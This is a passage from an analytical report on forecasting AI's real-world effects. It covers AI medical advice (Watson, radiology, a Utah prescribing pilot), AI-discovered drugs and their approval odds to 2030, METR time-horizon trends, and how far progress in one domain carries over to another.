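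Approval times for ordinary drugs are a poor basis for forecasting this route, because the agency is partly judging a manufacturing method that can serve many patients. Production will probably become the slowest stage. If each therapy occupies a team for six months, ten teams can treat 20 patients a year. Better forecasts would therefore predict the number of patients treated, based on the number of teams and the time each case takes.

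### AI advice: Watson, radiologists and a Utah pilot

IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon chose cancer care as one of Watson's main uses. In October 2013, the company and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would support the hospital's mission to end cancer, beginning with leukaemia. By early 2017, University of Texas auditors had found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project without using the system with patients. The Watson prototype also did not work with the hospital's new medical records software.

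IBM developed a second product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sold it to hospitals abroad. In 2017 IBM said that by the end of the year the software would cover cancers making up about 80% of the world's cases. This target was measurable, but IBM could meet it without helping any patients, because covering a cancer meant only that the software gave advice on it.

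The most favourable evidence has a similar weakness, because it does not show that patients live longer. At a hospital in Bangalore, Watson's advice agreed with that of a panel of doctors in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This shows that software can reproduce specialists' advice, which may help a hospital that has no specialists. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and the training of Watson on invented cases. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

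Watson for Oncology failed mainly at the reliability stage, and the Houston project failed before it was put to use because it did not fit the hospital's systems. Watson had won a quiz show by finding facts in text, but this was weak evidence that it could compare treatments for a patient.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong later in the process. In autumn 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

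The longer deadline passed in the autumn of 2026, and the prediction about capability has held up much better than the advice. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings of breast scans, and the programme found more cancers. But demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists in 2023 who were treating patients on Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people. It expected around 47,000 by 2055 even if the number of training posts did not grow.

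Mousa gives several reasons: radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, most of the software handles one narrow question, and hospitals tend to order more scans when reading them becomes quicker. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In terms of the five stages, he estimated when capability would arrive and treated that as the date of uptake.

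Following his advice would have caused a shortage of radiologists. US radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so closing the programmes after 2016 would have begun to reduce the supply around 2022. With 1,000 fewer new radiologists a year, the country would have been short of about 5,000 by 2026, more than an eighth of the 2023 workforce. A hospital that hires too many trainees can correct the mistake much faster.

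Utah has recently begun to let AI make some prescribing decisions that used to need a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had started a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a US first. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a doctor had written the original prescriptions.

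Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Regulators rarely state so exactly how much evidence they want before they loosen control, which makes the pilot unusually easy to follow.

The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for failure-free miles shows how much the early stages can establish. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below

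−ln(0.05) / 100 ≈ 3%.

After 500 cases without a mistake, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm. A drug with a dangerous side effect in one patient in 10,000 would need about 30,000 cases, so the acne pilot is of little use for forecasting when AI will prescribe heart medicines on its own.

### The most advanced AI-designed drugs

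A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug as of October 2026, and three candidates had reached Phase 3 or beyond.

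Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for the rival pill Sotyktu. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Side effects are the main doubt. Takeda reported serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib in its Phase 3 studies and in fewer than 1% on placebo, though it identified no new safety problem.

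Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, can more fairly be called an AI drug, because generative AI proposed both its target protein and the molecule that blocks it. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20 mL on placebo. With three doses and a placebo, each group had only about 18 patients, so the difference could shrink considerably in a larger trial. Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026, and main results should follow in October 2029.

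The third candidate, GB-0895 from Generate Biomedicines, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would receive every six months. Generate used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer. Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029.

Other candidates have failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI. It did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). A molecule chosen by AI can hit its target very well and still fail, because hitting the target may not help the patient.

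### How much time AI can save

According to OpenAI, a drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from the first laboratory work to approval. If a drug would take 12 years and AI shortens the laboratory work by two, approval comes after ten years, a sixth sooner. The saving seems small because most of the time is spent in trials. OpenAI puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years, which leaves 3.7 of the 12 years for everything before it.

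The consultancy Boston Consulting Group makes much bolder claims. In *The future of Biopharma with E2E AI transformation*, it says AI has cut discovery from four or five years to eight months and can speed up trials by 20%. The table applies these claims to the same twelve-year path, treating the 20% speed-up as a 20% cut in trial time.

| Change | Total time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work two years shorter | 10.0 years | 17% |
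| Laboratory work cut to eight months | 9.0 years | 25% |
| Trials 20% shorter | 10.3 years | 14% |
| Laboratory work cut to eight months and trials 20% shorter | 7.3 years | 39% |

Even without a laboratory stage, the path would take 8.3 years. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, and the eight-month figure probably describes successful projects, so the lower rows are closer to a best case than to a forecast. These rows also show why Epoch AI could base its forecast of 2030 approvals on trials already under way.

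The chance that a drug fails in trials matters more to a forecast than the time trials take. BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, followed drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 52% passed Phase 1, 29% of those passed Phase 2, 58% of those passed Phase 3, and 91% of the remainder won approval. Overall, about 8% of drugs entering trials were approved, or roughly one in 13.

AI-discovered drugs have done better in Phase 1. In a study that Murphy and colleagues showed their panel, the 24 that had completed it had a success rate of 80% to 90%. Raising the Phase 1 rate from 52% to 85% and leaving the other rates alone brings the overall chance of approval to 13%, or about one in eight drugs. But Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and the same study found a Phase 2 success rate of only about 40%, close to the usual industry rate it cited. Bilodeau also warns that the early advantage might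 not last. If AI mainly produces safer molecules that do not work, more of them will pass Phase 1 and fail in Phase 2, after companies have spent more money.

Another reason for caution is that earlier advances in laboratory technology did not make medicines cheaper, because companies still had to find out which molecules helped people. OpenAI notes that drug research output per dollar has fallen roughly 80-fold since 1950, even though DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold and a method for making many molecules at once improved 800-fold.

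### How many approvals by 2030

In the LEAP background note, Phase 1 took an average of 2.3 years, Phase 2 took 3.6, Phase 3 took 3.3, and the step from Phase 3 to approval took 1.3. At that pace, a drug that enters Phase 3 today would win approval in about mid-2031, and one that enters Phase 1 today in about 2037. Most of the AI drugs approved by the end of 2030 will therefore probably be ones that have already started or finished Phase 3.

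Companies don't have to disclose the use of AI when they register a trial, so the numbers in the earlier phases are uncertain. The study that LEAP cited found 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials in December 2023. The calculation below assumes there are now about 40 in Phase 2 and 60 in Phase 1.

| Candidates | Chance of US approval by the end of 2030 | Expected approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 95% | 0.95 |
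| GB-0895 | 26% | 0.26 |
| Rentosertib | 3% | 0.03 |
| About 40 in Phase 2 | 1% each | 0.40 |
| About 60 in Phase 1 | Close to zero | 0.00 |
| Total | | 1.64 |

Zasocitinib gets a little more than the usual 91% because its trial results are strong. For GB-0895, a 58% chance of passing Phase 3 and a 90% chance of approval after that give a 52% chance overall. Results in early 2029 followed by 1.3 years of preparation and review would lead to approval in mid-2030, but trials often run late, so the table halves the 52%. Rentosertib has a low chance because all 47 centres in its Phase 3 trial are in China, and the FDA would probably want evidence from other countries. Its chance of approval in China by 2030 is much higher, perhaps 20%.

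The estimate for each Phase 2 drug is 1% rather than zero because the FDA sometimes approves drugs for cancers and rare diseases before Phase 3 results. This is the weakest estimate in the table, and doubling it would raise the total to 2.0.

If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 48% chance of exactly one approval, 36% of two, 11% of three and 2% of none. A forecast of one to three approvals therefore has about a 95% chance of being right, though a forecaster who doubts the Phase 2 assumptions might extend the range to four.

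The choice of success rates has a small effect on the expected total. AIAIAI.FYI quotes FDA guidance in which 25% to 30% of drugs move on from Phase 3, about half of BIO's figure. Using the FDA rate would lower the total by less than 0.2, because zasocitinib has already finished Phase 3.

Some people in the industry expected far more. BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* describes a survey of 250 pharmaceutical companies with a forecast that 52% of new drugs approved by 2030 will have been discovered or developed using AI. At 50 approvals a year, that would be 26 drugs. In Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*, an executive at the drug company Lilly more modestly forecast that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030. Zasocitinib may fulfil that forecast within months, if it counts as AI-discovered.

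### What counts as AI-discovered

Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its research president told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not call a compound identified in 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". Removing zasocitinib from the table reduces the expected number of approvals from 1.6 to 0.7 and raises the chance of none by 2030 from 2% to 48%. No plausible change in the success rates would have such a large effect.

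LEAP's definition is stricter still. It requires significant use of AI in a process that probably would not have occurred "without post-2022 AI capabilities".

| Definition | Zasocitinib | Rentosertib | GB-0895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or machine learning helped at some step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI found both the target and the molecule | No | Yes | No |
| Discovery needed AI capabilities from after 2022 | No | No | Doubtful |

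Rentosertib fails the last test because Insilico was already giving it to people by 2022. A definition broad enough to include any use of AI would count a success from years ago. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved that use in 2022.

The LEAP panel forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the top quarter of experts gave 50% or more and the bottom quarter 10% or less. Unusually for LEAP, superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, with a median of 45%. The public's median was 15%.

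The experts disagree partly about the future of drug research and partly about what counts as "AI-discovered". One expert assumed a broad definition because the background note cited a study that used one. Another who excluded older statistical methods could expect the same drugs to reach the market by 2040 and still give a very different answer.

A misread base rate may also have contributed. One panellist claimed that 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered, and concluded that slightly more than 9% of newly approved drugs would be AI-discovered ten years later. In the background note, however, 9% was the share of AI drug programmes that had reached trials (15 of about 160). AI's share of all trials can't be calculated from that figure.

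The measure also covers only drugs approved in the year of the question or the year before, so zasocitinib could count towards the 2027 answer but not the 2030 one, however well it sells.

Sales data from the background note give a rough idea of what it could do to the 2027 answer. A new drug earns about $600 million on average in its third year, or 52% of its peak. Drugs earn 20% of their peak in the first year and 41% in the second, which works out at about $230 million and $470 million. With 50 approvals a year, the drugs approved in 2026 and 2027 would together earn

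50 × $230 million + 50 × $470 million = $35 billion

in 2027. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually sell $5 billion a year. A first year at 20% of that would be $1 billion, or about 3% of the total. This is generous, since the analysts include diseases for which Takeda has not yet sought approval. Sotyktu earned only $291 million worldwide in 2025, its third year after launch. A similar path for zasocitinib would give about 0.3%. If the judge applies LEAP's definition literally, the answer is probably zero.

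The experts' 5% forecast for 2030 looks too high. About 100 drugs will win approval in 2029 and 2030, so the average one will account for about 1% of their combined sales. Reaching 5% would take five average AI-discovered drugs or one very successful one. If about three-quarters of the Phase 2 approvals fall in those two years, the approvals table implies a slightly better than even chance that no AI drug will be approved in that period, even under a broad definition. The experts may have expected companies to apply the AI label freely, which would raise the measured share without any change in the drugs.

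The 2040 question is more open, but the answer will become clearer long before then. It covers drugs approved in 2039 and 2040. Drugs take an average of 10.5 years to go from Phase 1 to approval, so these will enter Phase 1 around 2029, or around 2031 if AI makes trials 20% faster. The best early indicator is therefore the share of new Phase 1 trials between 2028 and 2031 that test AI-discovered molecules. To make that count usable, a forecaster should record, when each drug's first trial begins, whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule or only helped to screen it. Companies will have more reason to exaggerate AI's role once the drug succeeds.

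## Judging whether progress in one application carries over to another

A new application rarely has enough history to show a trend, so forecasters often borrow one from an application with better data. Someone who wants to know when AI agents will manage clinical trials, for instance, might start from how fast agents have improved at writing software. They could borrow the level of ability, the rate of improvement or both. The borrowed rate can be accurate even when the borrowed level is wrong, because an AI may be far worse at one job than at another and still be improving just as fast at both.

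### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. In 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked for the same growth in other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks with published AI scores and some indication of how long the tasks take a person.

The method adapts a logistic model from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. If a task takes a person time t, and an AI has a 50% time horizon of h, the chance that the AI succeeds is

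p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the chance of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches what Kwa and colleagues measured. For multiple-choice tests, METR added the chance of guessing correctly.

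Where results were available for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR estimated h and β together. Some leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both. METR then assumed that β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if every task takes a person 10 minutes and an AI solves 30% of them, its horizon is

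10 × 2^(ln(0.3/0.7)/0.6) ≈ 3.8 minutes.

If β were really 1.2, the answer would be 6.1 minutes. The assumption matters more the further a score is from 50%.

The human times came from very different sources:

| Test | Task | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Software and research | Timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | Estimates collected by OpenAI |
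| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | Thomas Kwa's typical times when preparing for job interviews |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's times on 28 practice problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | An assumed division of the exam's 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Two experts' times for each question |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from screen images | Length of human demonstrations |
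| WebArena | Using websites | Records of people doing the tasks |

METR increased some of these times to allow for human failures. People succeed at 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR counts a two-minute demonstration as 2/0.72, or about 2.8 minutes. This is the average time people would spend before one of them succeeded.

Using one man's practice times distorts the horizons more than the growth rate. If every human time on a test is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

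### What METR found

| Type of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use is the clearest case where the rate of progress carries over from another application but the level of performance does not. Its gap with software, 40 to 100 times, is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 21 to 27 months, so computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they occurred in more than 75% of a sample of failed OSWorld attempts. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying code.

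Tesla's figure of about 0.6 doublings a year comes from a website that collects reports of how far owners drive before they have to take over. METR converted the distances into minutes and multiplied by ln 2 to get the horizon, which is the time within which a system with a constant failure rate has a 50% chance of failing. If owners take over once an hour on average, the horizon is about 42 minutes. Owners may use the system mainly on roads they know it can handle, which would make the estimated horizon too high. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to estimate its horizon.

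A long drive is also a different kind of task from a long piece of programming. On its page of current time horizons, METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done a thousand times. An hour of driving is similarly made up mostly of short situations, one after another. The Tesla figure therefore measures reliability more than the difficulty of what the car can do. Its slow growth may have more to do with reliability than with driving. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability was improving slowly in AI agents too.

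A time horizon is meaningless for some tests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because the length of a video has little effect on how difficult the questions are.

### Five years at each rate

A quantity that doubles 0.6 times a year will double three times in five years, an eightfold increase. One that doubles every four months will double 15 times in the same period, growing by a factor of 32,768. At the faster rate, a horizon of 100 minutes would grow to about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work.

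The second result is not a usable forecast because nobody has timed people on tasks of that length, and METR has too few human times even for tasks that take a day. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded METR's own collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that were eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The update also shows how sensitive such a long extrapolation is to the choice of tasks and starting year. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and counting only models released since 2024 shortened it to 89.

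| Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|
| 165 days | About 2,100 times |
| 131 days | About 16,000 times |
| 89 days | About 1.5 million times |

The Tesla rate is slow, so this problem affects it less. A true rate of 0.4 or 0.8 doublings a year would give growth of 4 or 16 times, instead of 8. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, and one reanalysis is titled *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A forecaster could reasonably use the four-month rate for a year or two, but should then give several slower paths substantial probability.

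The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has kept growing so far. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The older trend, with a doubling every seven months, would not have reached a 40-hour horizon until early 2028.

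Measured horizons are less reliable than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks also affects the horizons. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded publicly available tasks.

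The choice of whom to time matters even more. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A horizon based on contractors' times can therefore greatly overstate what an AI could do in place of an experienced employee.

METR also warns that the tests in its comparison leave out most of the skills that managers and nurses need, and that only the computer-use tests represent areas where horizons are short. It adds that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train AI on them, and that researchers may create tests in areas where they already expect progress. A two-to-six-month doubling time is therefore probably too short for an application chosen at random.

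### Why scores on different tests rise together

If one underlying ability drove progress everywhere, a forecaster could borrow trends much more freely. The best evidence for such an ability is that models which do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories. (One passage on the page swaps those two figures.)

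Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single "general capability" factor accounted for about half the variance in models' benchmark scores. The factor gave similar positive weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and common sense. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog*, however, contrasts a 2023 study that found one general factor with another from the same year that found three.

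These correlations exaggerate how much abilities carry over, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose that each test score is the sum of a shared trend over time, with variance V, and independent differences between models, with variance W. The correlation between two tests is then

V / (V + W).

A correlation of 0.73 implies that V is about 2.7 times W. If the models came from a period half as long, V would fall to a quarter of its size and the correlation to about 0.40, even though the tests and the models' real abilities would be no different. Epoch AI also warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more highly.

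Developers could also be training their models separately for each kind of task. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, and the single underlying ability the "deep" one. The second-largest factor in its data offers a little evidence for the contingent explanation. This factor rises with performance on tasks that require a series of actions on a computer, and falls with performance on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this had not made its models equally exceptional at mathematics.

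About a year later, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either gains in general ability eventually carried over to mathematics or Anthropic invested in mathematics specifically, and the scores don't show which. If investment explains the progress, an application will improve mainly when companies pay for training data in that area, and those purchases would be a better early sign than scores on unrelated tests.

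Developers have also begun to build specialised systems on general models. In October 2024, Waymo published EMMA, a research model that plans a car's path from camera images and is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. A year later, researchers from Google and Yale announced a model of human cells built on Gemma, a family of language models. They used it to identify a drug that might help the immune system to recognise tumours, and laboratory tests on cells supported the prediction. Progress in language models can therefore carry over directly to driving and biology. But EMMA could process only a few images at a time and did not use laser or radar sensors, and a drug that shows promise in cells still has to go through years of trials.

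### Data, errors, equipment and permission

Image generators and self-driving cars both use neural networks to process pictures, but image generators reached millions of people within months of their public release, while self-driving cars are still spreading city by city. Two of the main reasons are the supply of data and the number of errors users can accept.

By 2022, developers of image generators could download a public list of more than five billion captioned pictures. Cars also produce plenty of ordinary video, but the valuable examples, such as dangerous situations, are rare. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles, collecting a thousand examples takes a billion miles. Waymo would need about seven and a half years to drive that far at its present pace in California. Simulation can produce examples much sooner, but engineers must first know which situations to simulate.

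The difference in acceptable errors is even larger. Suppose an image generator produces a satisfactory picture only 30% of the time. It can still be useful, because someone who asks for four pictures has a 76% chance of getting at least one good one (1 − 0.7⁴) and can delete the others. A passenger cannot discard a bad ride. American drivers have about one reported crash every 530,000 miles, or one in about 105,000 five-mile trips. To match them, a self-driving car must crash on fewer than 0.001% of those trips.

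The table adds physical equipment and permission, and compares two other applications.

| Application | Data | Acceptable errors | Equipment for wider use | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | Billions of captioned pictures online | Many, because users can discard them | Computers | Usually none |
| Coding agents | Public code, and new exercises that a computer can mark | Many, if tests or reviewers catch them | Computers | The employer |
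| Robotaxis | Rare situations that are slow to collect | Very few | Cars, depots and support staff | Regulators in each state |
| Drug design | Laboratory and trial results, which are slow and expensive | Many in the laboratory, few in patients | Laboratories, factories and clinics | Drug regulators |

Better general models could ease the shortage of data. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if skills learned from games and code transferred to areas where data are hard to collect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees that this is worth watching for. The opposing argument in their discussion is that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can spread.

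None of this would speed up progress in the other columns. A model that learns to drive from very few examples, for instance, would still need a car and a permit.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Progress also depends on whether a computer can tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers can train a model on millions of programming exercises because tests mark the answers automatically. No such test exists for choosing a promising research project, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

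In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than capability, will limit how fast society changes. On this view, rapid progress on verifiable tasks is weak evidence of progress on open-ended work, and even weaker evidence of AI's effects.

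They treat these limits as open to change. In medicine, for instance, they accept that clinical trials may hold AI back, then ask whether simulated testing and reformed regulators could make trials faster. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the length of a trial and allow for the possibility that it may change.

Their evidence includes an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers supplied their research questions, and the team gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

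METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. The experiment covered only two papers at one point in time, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of their team are known for a particular position in this debate. Steady improvement below the threshold can also go unnoticed when the verdict is only "useful" or "not useful".

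Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. However, all the tasks were scored automatically, so they were much tidier than choosing a research project. For open-ended work, a forecaster should therefore assume that models start at a lower level than their software scores suggest, and allow for slower improvement too.

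### Does driving foretell the path of AI agents?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks the history of self-driving cars is a useful guide to AI agents. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close, but by the time of the interview he still did not consider the job finished.

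Karpathy describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. He expects a similar pattern wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in professional software, where one error can expose millions of people's personal data.

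METR's figures imply slower progress than Karpathy's estimate. Each added nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer, which takes 3.3 doublings of the distance between failures. At METR's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, each nine takes 5.5 years. The disagreement is not surprising, because Karpathy was estimating from memory and METR relied on owners' reports from a different period. On either figure, going from 90% to 99.999% takes at least about seven years.

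AI agents may be faster. In METR's logistic model with β = 0.6, another nine on a given task requires

ln(10) / 0.6 ≈ 3.8 doublings

of the time horizon. At four months per doubling, this takes about 15 months, and going from 90% to 99.999% takes about five years. This is optimistic, because the model may not hold at such high success rates. METR found that AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and tried a version of the curve with success capped at 99.5%. With that cap, an agent would never reach 99.9%, however long its horizon became.

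Patel objected that much of the decade in self-driving went into teaching cars to recognise what they saw and cope with unfamiliar situations, and that today's general models already have some of that ability. He suggested that moving an agent into a new job might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much work this ability really saves, since language models still make many mistakes.

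Patel's best objection was that adding another AI agent costs less than adding another robotaxi, because it requires only computing power rather than another car. Karpathy granted this, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

This objection is stronger when work is easier to check in one application than in the other. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its programming tasks wrong, and automatic tests and a human reviewer catch 99% of the mistakes. Checking then cuts the share of tasks with an uncaught error from 10% to 0.1% without any improvement in the agent. A passenger in a robotaxi has no comparable way to inspect a turn before the car makes it.

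Experience with self-driving cars therefore suggests that an impressive demonstration will come years before agents can work unsupervised where mistakes are expensive and hard to catch, such as in transferring money. It is little help in predicting how quickly agents will spread where people can check their work. Events since the interview fit this distinction. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a 2026 blog post about Karpathy's more recent views, says that the agentic workflow "now works" and quotes him as feeling that he is becoming the bottleneck because he still has to direct his agents.

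### Combining a domain's own data with other domains

A forecaster does not have to choose between a domain's own short record and the average of other domains. Partial pooling combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate,

where the weight on the domain's own rate is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the typical error in the domain's own measured rate, and τ is how much the true rates of similar domains typically differ from their average. If σ is small, the domain's own record is reliable and w is close to 1. If τ is small, the domains are very similar and the average gets most of the weight.

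Suppose that a new application has improved by 1 doubling a year, with σ = 1. Similar domains average 3 doublings a year, with τ = 1.5. The weight is 2.25/(2.25 + 1) ≈ 0.69, and the estimate is

0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings a year.

The result depends on how well the forecaster has measured the new application:

| Error in its own rate (σ) | Weight on its own rate | Estimate, in doublings a year |
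|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.6 |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate's standard deviation is σ × √w, which is 0.83 doublings a year when σ is 1. At 1.6 doublings a year, performance grows about 270-fold in five years. It grows about 15-fold if the rate is one standard deviation lower, and about 4,800-fold if it is one higher. Partial pooling gives a more sensible central estimate, but a five-year forecast remains very uncertain.

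The forecaster can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared measurement error from the variance of the measured rates across domains. If the variance is 3.25 and the average squared error is 1, τ² is 2.25 and τ is 1.5. The estimate is rough with only four or five domains, so it is worth trying a larger and a smaller value of τ as well.

The choice of domains to compare matters more than the formula. Suppose the application with 1 doubling a year controls a warehouse robot, and the forecaster compares it only with other physical systems. If these average 0.8 doublings a year, with τ = 0.4, the estimate falls from 1.6 to 0.83 doublings a year, and predicted growth over five years falls from about 270 times to about 18 times.

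Some domains are too different to pool. The rates must measure the same thing, so a forecaster should not average the growth of robotaxis' share of rides, which measures adoption, with the growth of a time horizon, which measures capability. Tesla's minutes between interventions are also a doubtful match for the length of programming tasks, even though both are measured in minutes.

The forecaster should also have no strong reason, before seeing the rates, to expect faster progress in some domains than in others. A known obstacle in one domain, such as a compulsory eight-year trial, would be such a reason. If the rates form two clusters, one near 0.5 and another near 4, the overall average describes neither, so it is better to pool within each cluster. If a cluster has too few domains to pool, the forecaster can keep the new domain's own estimate and give it a wider range.

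### Questions to ask before borrowing a trend

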